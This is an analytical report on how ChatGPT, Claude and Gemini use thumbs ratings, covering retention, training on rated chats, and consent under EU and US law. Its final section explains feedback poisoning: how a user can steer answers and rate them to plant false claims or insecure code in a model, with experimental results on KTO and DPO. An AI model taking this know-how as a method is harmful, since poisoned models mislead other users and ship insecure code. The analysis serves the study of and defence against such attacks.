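| Business accounts | No training by default; silent on thumbs in Business and Enterprise | Rated chats may enter training; owners can turn ratings off | Separate terms, not checked | No review or training for Workspace users |
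| Licence over feedback | Any use, without payment; the European terms list purposes | Any use, without payment | General terms not checked | General terms not checked |

"Silent" means that the company's pages about ratings or training don't address the point, so the company may or may not do it. Every entry for Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek is "not checked".

### How much a rating takes

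None of these products limits the feedback record to the answer the user rated. OpenAI's API Playground comes closest. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, a user who gives a thumbs-down there can choose to share the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files. For ChatGPT, OpenAI writes "the entire conversation" but doesn't explain whether that includes messages the user sends after rating. Anthropic's wording for Claude doesn't make this clear either.

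Anthropic's feedback record leaves out the raw content that Claude fetches through connectors from services such as Google Drive, unless that content has been copied directly into the conversation. If Claude summarises a Drive document, however, the summary is part of its answer. Anthropic makes no exception for such summaries, so the record could still reveal much of what was in the document.

Google collects more, since the 24 hours of chats it collects when Keep Activity is off include any uploads and Connected Apps data in them. Google describes the context it collects as "including" those chats, so 24 hours may not be the limit. It also lists associated conversations among the material its teams review. Turning Keep Activity off disconnects some apps, including Google Workspace, which leaves the user with less connected data to share, but Phone, Messages and WhatsApp can still work with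 Gemini on Android.

Rating an answer in Gemini Notebook with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can send Google the user's source documents along with the answer. For example, someone who rates an audio summary of contracts could send Google the contracts. Google also collects any Gemini chats that the user has added to the notebook, even if Gemini's activity setting is off.

### Storage and human review

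Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives a normal retention period of 30 days for Claude users who don't allow training. A rating extends that to up to five years.

Deleting a chat may not shorten the five years that Anthropic keeps feedback data. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted conversation disappears from the user's history immediately and from the company's storage within 30 days, and Anthropic promises not to train future models on it. Anthropic states the five-year period for feedback in a separate paragraph and doesn't explain whether deleting the original chat also removes the copy in the feedback record.

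Once human reviewers have read a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, because it has disconnected the chat from the account. This protects the user from a reviewer who might look up the account, but it also makes the chat harder to find when the user wants it removed. OpenAI, by contrast, gives no retention period for ChatGPT ratings.

Even after de-linking, the conversation itself may contain a name, an employer or a rare illness. Anthropic says it also uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, but doesn't report how often they miss something. It promises not to combine a user's feedback with their other conversations. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data, which is weaker than a promise to separate ratings from accounts.

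Google tells users that specially trained teams of people review feedback, and asks users not to include anything confidential. That request is hard to follow when a user shared confidential information many messages before thinking of rating an answer. Anthropic describes narrower access, stating in its data privacy FAQ that it de-links data before any review and limits access to a small number of people involved in model training.

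### Temporary and incognito chats

ChatGPT and Gemini offer temporary chats, and Claude offers incognito chats. These chats stay out of the user's normal history, and all three companies say they don't train on them. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*, and an Enterprise customer can choose a longer period.

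The terms don't make clear whether rating an answer in a temporary or incognito chat allows the company to train on that chat. OpenAI promises not to train on temporary chats but, on the same page, reserves the right to train on any conversation that receives feedback. It doesn't explain which statement takes precedence. Anthropic's terms contain the same conflict, because their exception for feedback covers a user's inputs and outputs in general and doesn't exclude incognito chats.

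Google's wording is more reassuring. It says it doesn't train its AI models on temporary chats, and it attaches the condition about feedback only to ordinary chats with Keep Activity off. On that reading, a thumbs-down in a temporary chat wouldn't make the chat training data. But Google keeps temporary chats partly to process feedback, and it doesn't exclude them from the last 24 hours of chats it collects when a user with Keep Activity off rates something else.

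### Surveys and reports in Claude Code

Key Discussions raises the concern that answering Claude Code's session survey would let Anthropic train on the whole session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, answering the survey does not allow this, even if the user agrees to share the transcript.

When a user shares a conversation, Anthropic also receives the transcripts of any subagents (helper agents that Claude started) and the raw log file. Its software removes API keys and other credentials for outside services if they match known patterns, but it uploads source code and file contents unchanged.

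Anthropic has loosened its rules for written feedback in Claude Code. An earlier version of the policy promised not to train generative models on users' feedback and limited transcript storage to 30 days, citing the transcripts' "potentially sensitive nature". Anthropic now keeps transcripts sent with the /feedback command for five years and may use them to improve its products and services. It has dropped the promise not to train on feedback, and its consumer terms allow such training.

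### Who decides in a business

Members of an organisation that uses OpenAI's API can't send ratings from the Playground by default. Only an owner of the organisation can turn the feature on, for all projects or just some. By sharing data, the organisation confirms that it has permission to do so. Customers with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't store their data, can't turn the feature on.

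Anthropic lets members of a Team or Enterprise plan rate answers unless an owner turns off the "Rate chats" setting. An employer that has never looked for this setting may wrongly believe its contract keeps all staff conversations out of training.

Even when Workspace users rate an answer in Gemini Notebook, Google's reviewers don't see their uploads, questions or answers, and Google doesn't use this material to train AI models. This is the clearest exemption among the three companies, and it shows that a provider can accept ratings from business users without claiming the right to train on their conversations. For the main Gemini app, Google refers work and school users to separate terms.

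OpenAI's terms are less clear about ratings in ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI puts its warning about rated conversations under services for individuals, and says that organisations share nothing unless they "explicitly opt-in". It doesn't say whether an employee's rating could count as opting in. The Key Discussions writer pays for two ChatGPT Business seats, despite needing only one, to get stronger privacy promises, and still never rates answers.

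### The licence over feedback

Terms of service usually give the company a licence to use feedback, including suggestions and ratings, without paying for it. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* allow the company to use feedback to provide, maintain, develop and improve its services. The general terms, effective 1 January 2026, are broader. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks changes in companies' terms, summarises them as letting OpenAI use feedback without restriction or compensation.

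Anthropic may use feedback "however we choose", and it stores the related conversation "as part of your Feedback". The licence therefore appears to cover everything the user wrote in that conversation as well as the rating itself. Users still keep their rights in what they wrote.

Anthropic's consumer terms also make users responsible for some of the legal risk. Users promise that they have the rights needed to submit their material, and they agree to cover Anthropic's losses from certain claims, including claims arising from their feedback. These clauses could apply if someone rates a conversation containing a colleague's confidential report. Local law may limit them, and it may also affect whether a click gives valid permission to train.

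### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they had agreed or if it had flagged the conversations for safety review. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* listed feedback mechanisms alongside "otherwise explicitly opting into training" as ways of agreeing, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was one of the few ways an ordinary Claude conversation could become training data.

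In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would let consumers choose whether to allow training on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window and had until 8 October to accept the new terms. After that date, they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. The change covered new and resumed chats.

Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks online terms. Both descriptions have some basis, because users had to make a selection and the new terms allow training unless the user opts out.

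The permission attached to ratings changed less than its place in the terms. Rating an answer had been a way to opt in to training, and it became an exception to opting out. A user who had refused training in the new window could now reverse that refusal for a single conversation by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Anthropic extended the retention period for chats used for training from 30 days to five years. It also set a five-year limit for feedback, including ratings, which it had kept for ten years under an earlier policy.

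Anthropic revised its privacy policy again, effective 8 July 2026. According to a comparison by ConductAtlas, Anthropic used to write that it "will store" the entire conversation when a user rates an answer, and now writes that it "may store" it. The wording of the exception to the opt-out barely changed. ConductAtlas later described the revision as expanding training on opted-out users' material, but its own comparison shows that the exception was already in the January version.

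The clause about storing the whole conversation was still in the policy on 12 September, according to ConductAtlas' *Feedback storage of full conversation*. ConductAtlas captured a newer version of the policy on 21 October but hadn't yet checked that version for the clause.

Anthropic's July summary for users, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, says that "you can control whether your conversations are used to improve Anthropic's AI models". That is true of the account setting, but the summary doesn't mention that a rating overrides it.

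### The Stanford review of six developers

In the broadest comparison of such terms, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University examined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other documents. They also opened accounts and collected the policies shown during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories based mostly on California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

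The researchers concluded that all six developers appear to train on consumers' chats by default. They counted Anthropic because it had announced a change to its terms before they published. The developers typically excluded business customers' data. Some kept chats indefinitely, and four of the six appeared to include children's chats in training.

They also found that companies often left important details out of their main privacy policies. They had to read six documents for OpenAI alone. This is still a problem, since OpenAI has two versions of its page on training and only one includes the warning about ratings.

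On ratings, they found that Anthropic's and Google's policies said the companies train on user feedback. They recorded "Not Specified" for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, meaning the documents were silent or ambiguous. OpenAI's help page now specifies whether the company trains on feedback. At Meta, Han and colleagues trained experimental models on predicted heart reactions, and Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs to choose training answers, so the lack of a clear policy statement did not mean that the company made no use of ratings.

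King and colleagues' review is good evidence of what the six companies permitted themselves to do, but it can't establish what went into any model. A company can reserve a right that it doesn't use, or use it for some models and not others. King and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, despite words such as "may", companies are training on chats unless they explicitly deny it.

The paper also contradicts itself in places. The researchers write that Google offers no clear way to opt out of training, but a table lists Google as having one. The table matches Google's current notice, under which users can turn Keep Activity off. The text also includes OpenAI among companies that may train on uploaded files, but the table marks OpenAI's position on uploaded documents as unspecified.

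Parts of the review are now out of date. Google has updated its Gemini privacy notice, most recently in June 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also issued new terms. The findings on Microsoft and Meta describe their terms as of May 2025 and have not been checked for later changes.

### A medical letter and a late thumbs-down

Suppose a woman who has opted out of model training uploads a letter from her hospital and asks a chatbot to explain the diagnosis. Twelve messages later, she asks how to get to the clinic. The chatbot gives her directions to the wrong building, and she presses thumbs-down to complain about them.

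In ChatGPT, OpenAI may now train on the entire conversation. It doesn't say whether that includes an uploaded file, though its equivalent rule for the API Playground mentions files. Even without the letter, the conversation contains her questions and ChatGPT's explanation of the diagnosis. OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps the rating or promise to de-link it. Its general efforts to reduce personal information might remove her name, but she has no way to know.

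Anthropic's terms for Claude are more specific and give the company at least as much permission. Its privacy policy treats uploaded content as part of a user's inputs, and says the company "will" train on inputs that a user reports through feedback, even if the user has opted out of training. If an opted-out user uploads a letter and gives the answer a thumbs-down, Anthropic may keep the conversation for up to five years instead of deleting it after the normal 30 days. De-linking removes her email address, but her name and hospital number could still be in the letter, depending on how well the filters work.

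If Claude had read the letter through a connector, the feedback record would leave out the raw file but still include Claude's explanation of the diagnosis. Since January 2026, Anthropic has also had a separate privacy policy for consumer health data. According to its summary, the policy applies to people in certain US states who connect outside health apps to Claude, so uploading a letter doesn't seem to bring her under it.

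If Keep Activity is off in Gemini, the thumbs-down lets Google collect the conversation, the letter and her other chats from the past 24 hours. Google's reviewers may read this material, and the company may use it to develop its AI and keep it for up to three years, disconnected from her account. Google's wording suggests the company wouldn't train on the letter if she had used a temporary chat.

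According to King and colleagues, as of May 2025 Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training and said it removed names, contact details and sensitive personal data from chats before training on them. Those terms should have kept the letter itself out of training, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Microsoft trained on user feedback. They found no clear way to opt out at Meta. The current position at both companies has not been checked, nor has the outcome at xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek.

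Her employer's choice of software could matter as much as her own settings. On a Claude Team plan, the same thumbs-down could make the letter available for training unless the plan's owner had turned ratings off. In Gemini Notebook on a Workspace account, she could complain about the directions without the letter being shown to reviewers or used for training.

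## Whether a click counts as consent

In the medical-letter case, a woman who had opted out of training pressed thumbs-down on some bad directions, which let the company train on a conversation about her diagnosis. A company could argue that she agreed to this, because she acted voluntarily (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work without ratings) and the company's terms explained what it may do with rated conversations. Some feedback forms repeat this when the user clicks. For example, a form pictured on OpenAI's help page for API customers states that OpenAI may use the current chat to improve and train its models.

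A thumbs-down also resembles a bug report, and people who report a bug expect someone to look at what went wrong. On this view, the rating should take precedence over the opt-out because it is a later and more specific instruction.

The comparison justifies some use of the conversation, because an engineer can't fix wrong directions without seeing the question and the answer. But it doesn't justify also giving the company a diagnosis mentioned twelve messages earlier, or training a model on it.

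No regulator appears to have ruled on whether a rating counts as consent to training, and there seems to be no formal complaint specifically about ratings. The closest to a complaint is the blog post by Key Discussions, which is one user's grievance. The answer therefore depends on general privacy law.

### Consent under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal basis for using information about identifiable people. Consent is one of the six bases in Article 6. Article 4(11) defines it as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action, that a person agrees to the use of their data.

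Article 7 also requires the company to be able to prove that the person consented. If the company asks for consent within a longer document, the request must stand apart from the rest and use plain language. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

Pressing a thumb is an action, but it expresses an opinion about an answer. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar problem in 2019, in a case about Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery. The court held that pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't show that a player had agreed to cookies, because a company can't infer consent to one thing from a wish for another. A company makes much the same inference if it treats a thumb as consent to training when only its terms connect the two.

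Most users probably don't know about the connection, either. King and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely read privacy policies, let alone understand them, and that reading them all would take hundreds of hours. The Key Discussions writer read OpenAI's wording and, as a result, never rates anything. That is only one person, but it suggests some people who rate would stop if they knew.

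Even users who know that ratings help with training may not mean to share the whole conversation. The wording on ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons mentions only the user's choice, not the surrounding messages.

Companies' best argument that a click counts as consent is that it is freely given, since someone who never rates keeps the full service and loses only a chance to comment. But the GDPR's recitals (its explanatory introduction) presume that consent isn't free if people can't agree separately to separate uses where that would be appropriate. A company can collect a rating without the conversation, as Anthropic does with its session survey in Claude Code. In the ordinary Claude app, a user can't complain about directions without also sharing the diagnosis she mentioned in the same conversation.

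How companies handle withdrawal is harder to defend, because a user can give a rating with one click, but deleting the chat may not remove the feedback record. De-linking feedback from a user's identity can also leave the company unable to prove that the user consented. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful, so withdrawing after training may achieve little unless the company can also remove the data's effects from the model.

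Under these rules, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down is very unlikely to count as valid consent if only the terms of service explain how the rating is used. A feedback form comes much closer if it tells users, before they send anything, that the whole conversation may be used for training.

### Training without consent

A company can train lawfully in the EU even if a click does not count as consent. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR allows it to use personal data for its "legitimate interests" unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh them. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that AI providers already often rely on this basis for training, although lawyers dispute it.

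The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained how to apply this basis in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion sets out three conditions, all of which a company must meet. It ranks no legal basis above another and doesn't analyse consent or mention ratings.

The company needs an interest that is lawful, real and clearly stated. One of the EDPB's examples is developing a conversational agent to assist users, so training on ratings should qualify.

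The data must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well. Preference tuning needs the prompt and the answer, and sometimes earlier messages, because a reply such as "yes, the second one" makes no sense alone. But directions to a clinic make sense without the earlier message that mentioned a diagnosis. Collecting every conversation whole isn't necessary just because it saves the company from deciding which messages matter.

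Finally, the company has to weigh its interest against the user's, and much depends on what the user could reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that a passage in a privacy policy doesn't by itself create that expectation. It also suggests asking whether the data would affect only the user's own service or change the service for all customers. This matters for ratings because someone who presses thumbs-down may think they are correcting their own chat.

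The EDPB also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify large-scale data use that people didn't expect. Meta had gathered data about people's activity well beyond Facebook. A company can more easily justify using conversations that people chose to rate.

The case becomes harder when the user has opted out, because someone who has told the company not to train on their conversations probably doesn't expect it to do so. The EDPB lists an unconditional opt-out, offered before any data use begins, among the safeguards that can tip the balance in a company's favour. An opt-out that stops working when the user rates a response isn't unconditional, so it should count for less.

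Other safeguards on the EDPB's list would suit ratings. A company could replace names and email addresses with fake ones, or wait a reasonable period between collecting the data and training on it, which would give users time to take back a misclick.

People also have a right under Article 21 to object for reasons relating to their own situation. The company must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. The article contains no exception for people who later rate an answer. A company that treats a rating as cancelling an objection would have to show that the user meant it that way, which is as difficult as showing that the user meant a rating as consent.

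### Health and other sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR bars companies from using data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, which requires an express statement of agreement, but not legitimate interests. A user who gives a thumbs-down to a chatbot's directions has not expressly agreed to the use of a diagnosis mentioned in the same chat.

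The EDPB left sensitive data out of its analysis but restated a strict rule from the Meta judgment. When a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies to it. A feedback record that mixes a diagnosis with a request for directions could easily fall under this rule. The company might reply that its filters can separate the two, but it would need to show that they work. This is probably the most serious legal weakness in collecting whole conversations.

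### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering a change that would make it easier to train AI without consent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). One new article would state that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests.

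Regulators saw no need for the article. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* statement, issued with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, pointed out that Opinion 28/2024 already allows in some cases what the article would allow. National governments also opposed the article at first. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on a draft that rejected it. But on 21 October the governments agreed on a position that includes the article, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

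The Austrian privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that under the Council's text, companies' interests would automatically win and the promised safeguards would merely repeat duties companies already have. Cornelißen thinks the balancing test would survive, since it is part of Article 6(1)(f), on which the new article relies. Cornelißen's reading seems to fit the wording better, though noyb is right that a reference to existing duties adds little.

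Three details matter for ratings:

- **The right to object.** The Commission's recitals mentioned an unconditional right to object, according to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*. A company would struggle to fit an exception for ratings into such a right. The Council instead refers to Article 21, where the company can argue that its own grounds are stronger. It would apply that right to all AI uses of personal data, whatever their legal basis.
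- **Sensitive data.** The Council would tolerate such data in training sets if it is there only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. It isn't clear whether a diagnosis is "incidental" when the company deliberately stored the whole conversation.
- **De-linked records.** Data without names would no longer count as personal in the hands of a third party who couldn't identify the people. This could help an outside firm that receives de-linked ratings, but not a chat company that can still work out who wrote them.

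None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament presented a first draft report in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council and Commission can start only then. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). News that "the Digital Omnibus" is already in force refers to a separate law on the EU AI Act, published on 24 July 2026 (MediaLaws, *Digital Omnibus legislative tracker*).

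Even if the Council's position is adopted, the new article would not make a thumbs-up or thumbs-down count as consent, though it would give companies less reason to need consent.

### Children

Under Article 8 of the GDPR, a child below 16 can't consent alone to data use by an online service offered directly to children. A parent must give or authorise the consent. Each country can lower the age limit to as low as 13, so a twelve-year-old's thumbs-up or thumbs-down is never valid consent by itself anywhere in the EU, however clear the form is.

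A company can try to rely on legitimate interests instead, but Article 6(1)(f) calls for particular care where the person is a child. In the Meta judgment, the court's doubts about "product improvement" were strongest for children.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires an online service to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The act applies if the service is aimed at children or the company knows the user is under 13. It doesn't cover teenagers, but California requires opt-in consent before a business sells or shares the data of anyone it knows is under 16. A company that trains its own model on a teenager's chat may not be selling or sharing that data.

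These rules matter in practice because most of the developers that King and colleagues examined appeared to train on children's chats. A company that doesn't know a user's age can't tell whether that user's click could count as consent.

### People who never clicked

Users tell chatbots about their partners, patients, colleagues and friends. Under the GDPR, consent has to come from the person the data concerns, so a man who asks how to support a sister with depression can't consent for her when he rates the advice.

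The company would need to rely on legitimate interests to use her data, and its case is weaker than it is for his data. She may have no relationship with the company and no idea that the conversation exists. If so, she can't expect the training or object to it. Information about her depression is health data, so the company would also need an Article 9 exception, and it is hard to think of one that fits.

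Even if users or API customers promise by contract that they have the necessary rights, the sister still hasn't given permission. The promise may help decide who pays if she sues.

The Council's version of the Omnibus could make the company's position easier. noyb objects that the new article would also cover people who have never been customers of an AI company.

### Deception and quiet changes in the United States

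The United States has no general federal privacy law, so companies usually don't need consent to train on their users' chats. But they must avoid misleading people about it, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Disclosing the facts in fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

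The retailer Sears settled a 2009 FTC case over software that it had paid customers $10 to install. Sears had told them that the software would track their "online browsing". According to the FTC, it also recorded things like bank statements and prescription records, and Sears disclosed this only deep in a long licence agreement.

A training opt-out with an exception on another page raises a similar issue. OpenAI's March page on training and Anthropic's July summary of its privacy policy both leave out the exception for ratings. A lawyer could argue that both omissions are material, since some people who opted out would stop rating if they knew about the exception. But both companies disclose it elsewhere, and a rating exposes one conversation, whereas Sears's software exposed a household's online activity. The outcome is far from certain and could depend on the wording users see beside the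 setting and the rating button.

Changing the terms after collecting data can create a separate legal problem. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its policy and rented out data it had already collected. FTC staff warned in February 2024 that a company may likewise break the law if it quietly rewrites its terms to allow AI training on data it already holds.

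Anthropic's 2025 change for consumers wasn't quiet in this sense, because users saw a pop-up and had to choose. Anthropic also dropped its promise not to train on written feedback in Claude Code. That change is more of a concern, because training on old reports sent under the promise would resemble the Gateway case. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done so.

### California's stricter definition

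The California Consumer Privacy Act borrows most of the GDPR's definition of consent and adds restrictions. People must agree to a "narrowly defined particular purpose". Accepting general terms of use that mix data practices with unrelated matters doesn't count as consent. Neither does agreement that a company obtains through dark patterns, which are interfaces that substantially undermine a user's ability to choose.

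A company can create a dark pattern without intending to, because the state's regulations define the term mainly by a design's effect. The regulations also restrict some kinds of bundling. In their example, an app that uses location to show nearby petrol prices may not make users accept the sale of their location to data brokers as part of the same choice. A thumbs rating is somewhat similar if using it to comment on directions also gives permission to train on a diagnosis, although training the company's own model is closer to the original service than selling data is.

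A notice that appears only in the terms would not meet California's definition of consent. But that definition applies only where the law requires consent, and for most uses of data it doesn't. King and colleagues list Californians' rights, which include seeing, correcting and deleting their data, opting out of its sale or sharing, and limiting the use of sensitive information. None is a general right to stop the company that runs the chatbot from training on their data.

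The regulations require consent when a company uses data in a way that people wouldn't reasonably expect and that doesn't fit the context in which it collected the data. A company would reply that people expect a feedback button to be used to improve the product. That argument is fair for the rated answer, but much less convincing for the rest of the conversation or for a user who had opted out.

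### Four ways to ask

Companies could make the permission clearer by redesigning the button. There seem to be no published tests of how many ratings each design would lose, so the losses below are estimates based on how the designs work.

| Design | Strength as consent to training | What the company gets | Likely cost in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in the terms | Weak, since few people read it | Rating and conversation | Very low, though some informed users stop rating |
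| Notice in the feedback form | Moderate, if it appears before anything is sent | Rating and conversation | Low to moderate, as some users back out |
| Separate tick-box, empty by default | Strong for the user's own data | All ratings, but conversations only from those who tick | High for conversations, none for ratings |
| Rating without the conversation | None, and none needed | Rating only | Total for preference tuning, almost none for comparing models |

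A warning comes too late if the company stores the conversation as soon as the user clicks a rating and only then opens a form containing the warning. OpenAI's API Playground avoids this because pressing thumbs-down there gives the user the option to share the conversation.

A rating without the conversation is enough for an A/B test but useless for preference tuning, because the company wouldn't know which answer to encourage. A company that wants to do both could collect every rating and add a tick-box asking users for permission to collect the conversation too.

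A tick-box may be practical for the largest products. If only 1% of the users behind the 12 million weekly ratings estimated earlier ticked the box, the company would still get 120,000 rated conversations a week, more than the number of hearts Han and colleagues needed for their predictor. A small company with a thousandth of the users would get 120 a week and might reasonably say that is too few to use.

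The bigger drawback may be bias. People would probably tick the box less often after talking about illness, money or their marriage, so the company would learn least from the conversations where a flattering or careless answer can do the most harm. The present design is also biased, since people like the Key Discussions writer don't rate at all, and a tick-box might lead some of them to rate.

A company could also let users choose how much of the conversation to send, with only the rated answer and the question before it selected by default. Some examples would lose context that the model needs. But the woman with the hospital letter could then have reported the wrong directions without sharing her diagnosis, and her report would still have been useful for training.

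## Deliberate manipulation of models through ratings

A company that trains on rated conversations relies on people to rate honestly. Feedback poisoning means rating responses in order to change what a model later says to other people. Researchers have made it work on a small model in the laboratory, though some of their results were weak. No confirmed case in a major chat product seems to be public.

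### What an attacker can do

The attacker to worry about is an ordinary user. This person can write any prompt and rate any answer, but can't write the model's answers, see the training data or find out whether the provider trained on a particular rating. The attacker might want to spread a false rumour about a company, promote a product or make the model write insecure code.

A rating has the same effect on training whatever the rater's motive. Liu and colleagues found users praising unsafe answers, probably just because they were pleased with them, but a model trained on that praise would learn the same thing as if the users had intended sabotage.

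*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a study from MIT and IBM, gives three reasons why many people have considered training on ratings safe. A single person's ratings should have little effect among everyone else's. Preference tuning is thought to change a model's tone and style but not what it knows. And users can only rate what the model itself wrote. Most earlier poisoning experiments avoided this last obstacle by letting the attacker put finished answers straight into the training data.

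### Why a rating can affect other people's questions

Users can strongly influence a model's answers through their prompts, even though they can't write the answers themselves. Someone can usually get a model to state a false claim by asking it to. That does little harm by itself, since the claim appears only in that person's chat. But if the person gives the answer a thumbs-up and the company trains on it, the false claim becomes a training example of an answer people like.

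Because all users share the same weights, training that makes a claim more likely in one chat also affects other chats, especially those on the same subject. Developers normally want this, because they hope a thumbs-up on one clear explanation of mortgages will improve others. But a false claim about a bank can spread in the same way, from the attacker's chat to the answer a stranger gets about that bank.

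An attacker also benefits from rating consistently. Ordinary users' random mistakes mostly cancel out, but someone who always rates one claim up and the alternative down sends a much clearer signal, especially on a subject that hardly anyone else asks about.

### The LLM Hypnosis experiments

Hilel and colleagues tested the idea on Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with KTO, the method for learning from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The basic experiment used 2,000 rated answers. A simulated attacker supplied 10% of them, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of ordinary preference data.

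The attacker tried to teach the model invented facts, for example that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. To measure success, the researchers gave the model two statements about the subject and checked which one it assigned the higher probability. This was the invented statement 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. The figure rose to 97% when the researchers let the attacker write the answers too, so prompts and ratings alone produced between half and two-thirds of that increase.

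They also tried false financial news, such as an emergency interest rate rise by the US Federal Reserve, and code with a security flaw. The results below are from the 2025 version of the paper and all come from tests in which the model chose between given answers.

| What the attacker promoted | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Chosen before | Chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51–65% |
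| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The model still scored around 60% on a short test of general knowledge, compared with 63% before training. A company that checked only standard benchmarks would probably not notice anything wrong.

The two versions of the paper give different numbers of poisoned examples for the 73% result. In the 2025 version, Hilel and colleagues describe raising the number from 0 to 1,000, with 10,000 clean examples. In the 2026 revision, they give it as 100. Poisoned examples would make up about 9% of the data in the first case and only about 1% in the second. The larger number fits the original text better, since the researchers make the same 0-to-1,000 comparison with 2,000 clean examples and report success rates of 75% or more only with at least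 250 poisoned examples. It is also the more cautious number to use. The 73% result is therefore not reliable evidence that poisoning 1% of the ratings is enough.

Adding clean data weakened the attack somewhat in Hilel and colleagues' tests. Poisoning raised the false choices by 58 percentage points with 2,000 clean examples and by 41 with 10,000, which is nearly a third less. They conclude that adding clean data does little to stop the attack. This is roughly true within the range they tested, but a large product would have far more than 10,000 ratings.

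The clean data was also unusually easy to overcome. Zephyr had already trained on UltraFeedback, so it had little left to learn from those examples, and they were about unrelated subjects. In a real product, ratings from the many people who ask about the Federal Reserve would counteract the false story, but there would be no such ratings for wags because nobody asks about them. If the attack works in practice, it probably works best on obscure subjects, such as a small firm or a local politician.

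### Choosing a false claim and writing one

The attack on facts mostly failed when the model answered open questions, which people ask chatbots often; they rarely ask one to choose between two statements. For the 2026 revision, Hilel and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the model's free answers. The invented facts appeared in only 16% of those answers, even when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned.

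The judge's scoring may have missed milder effects. Repeating the planted claim counted for 70% of the score and subtler influence for 30%. An answer had to reach 40% to count as poisoned, so one that was slanted but did not repeat the claim could not qualify.

The training settings raise another doubt about the multiple-choice results. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the weights, to a fifth of its usual value, partly to stop the model from collapsing. The harsher settings used for the multiple-choice tests might therefore produce a model that no company would release.

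The result was different for insecure code, which appeared in 60% of the model's open-ended answers. The planted flaw made programs skip the check that a website is genuine before exchanging data with it, which could let a criminal intercept the data. One possible reason for the difference is that the flaw is a single setting in one line of code, whereas a model has to recall an invented animal without a cue. This is the most worrying result in the study, because programmers may run such code without reading every line. But the attacker in the 2025 code experiment supplied 40% of the training data, which no lone user could do in a popular product.

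The training method also made a large difference. When Hilel and colleagues replaced KTO with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, and matched the other conditions as closely as they could, the effects were only 11% and 5%. No chat company is known to use KTO on its users' thumbs ratings, so it isn't clear that the stronger results apply to any real product.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap between how a model ranks answers and what it writes. The researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs used to train two models, Pythia and Qwen, with DPO, aiming to make them volunteer negative opinions about AI whenever it came up. This worked 30% of the time for Pythia and 7% for Qwen, even though the attacker could supply the answers. The researchers checked whether the models had learned to rank the poisoned answers above the clean ones, and concluded that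 this preference carried over only partly to new answers.

### How many ratings an attacker would need

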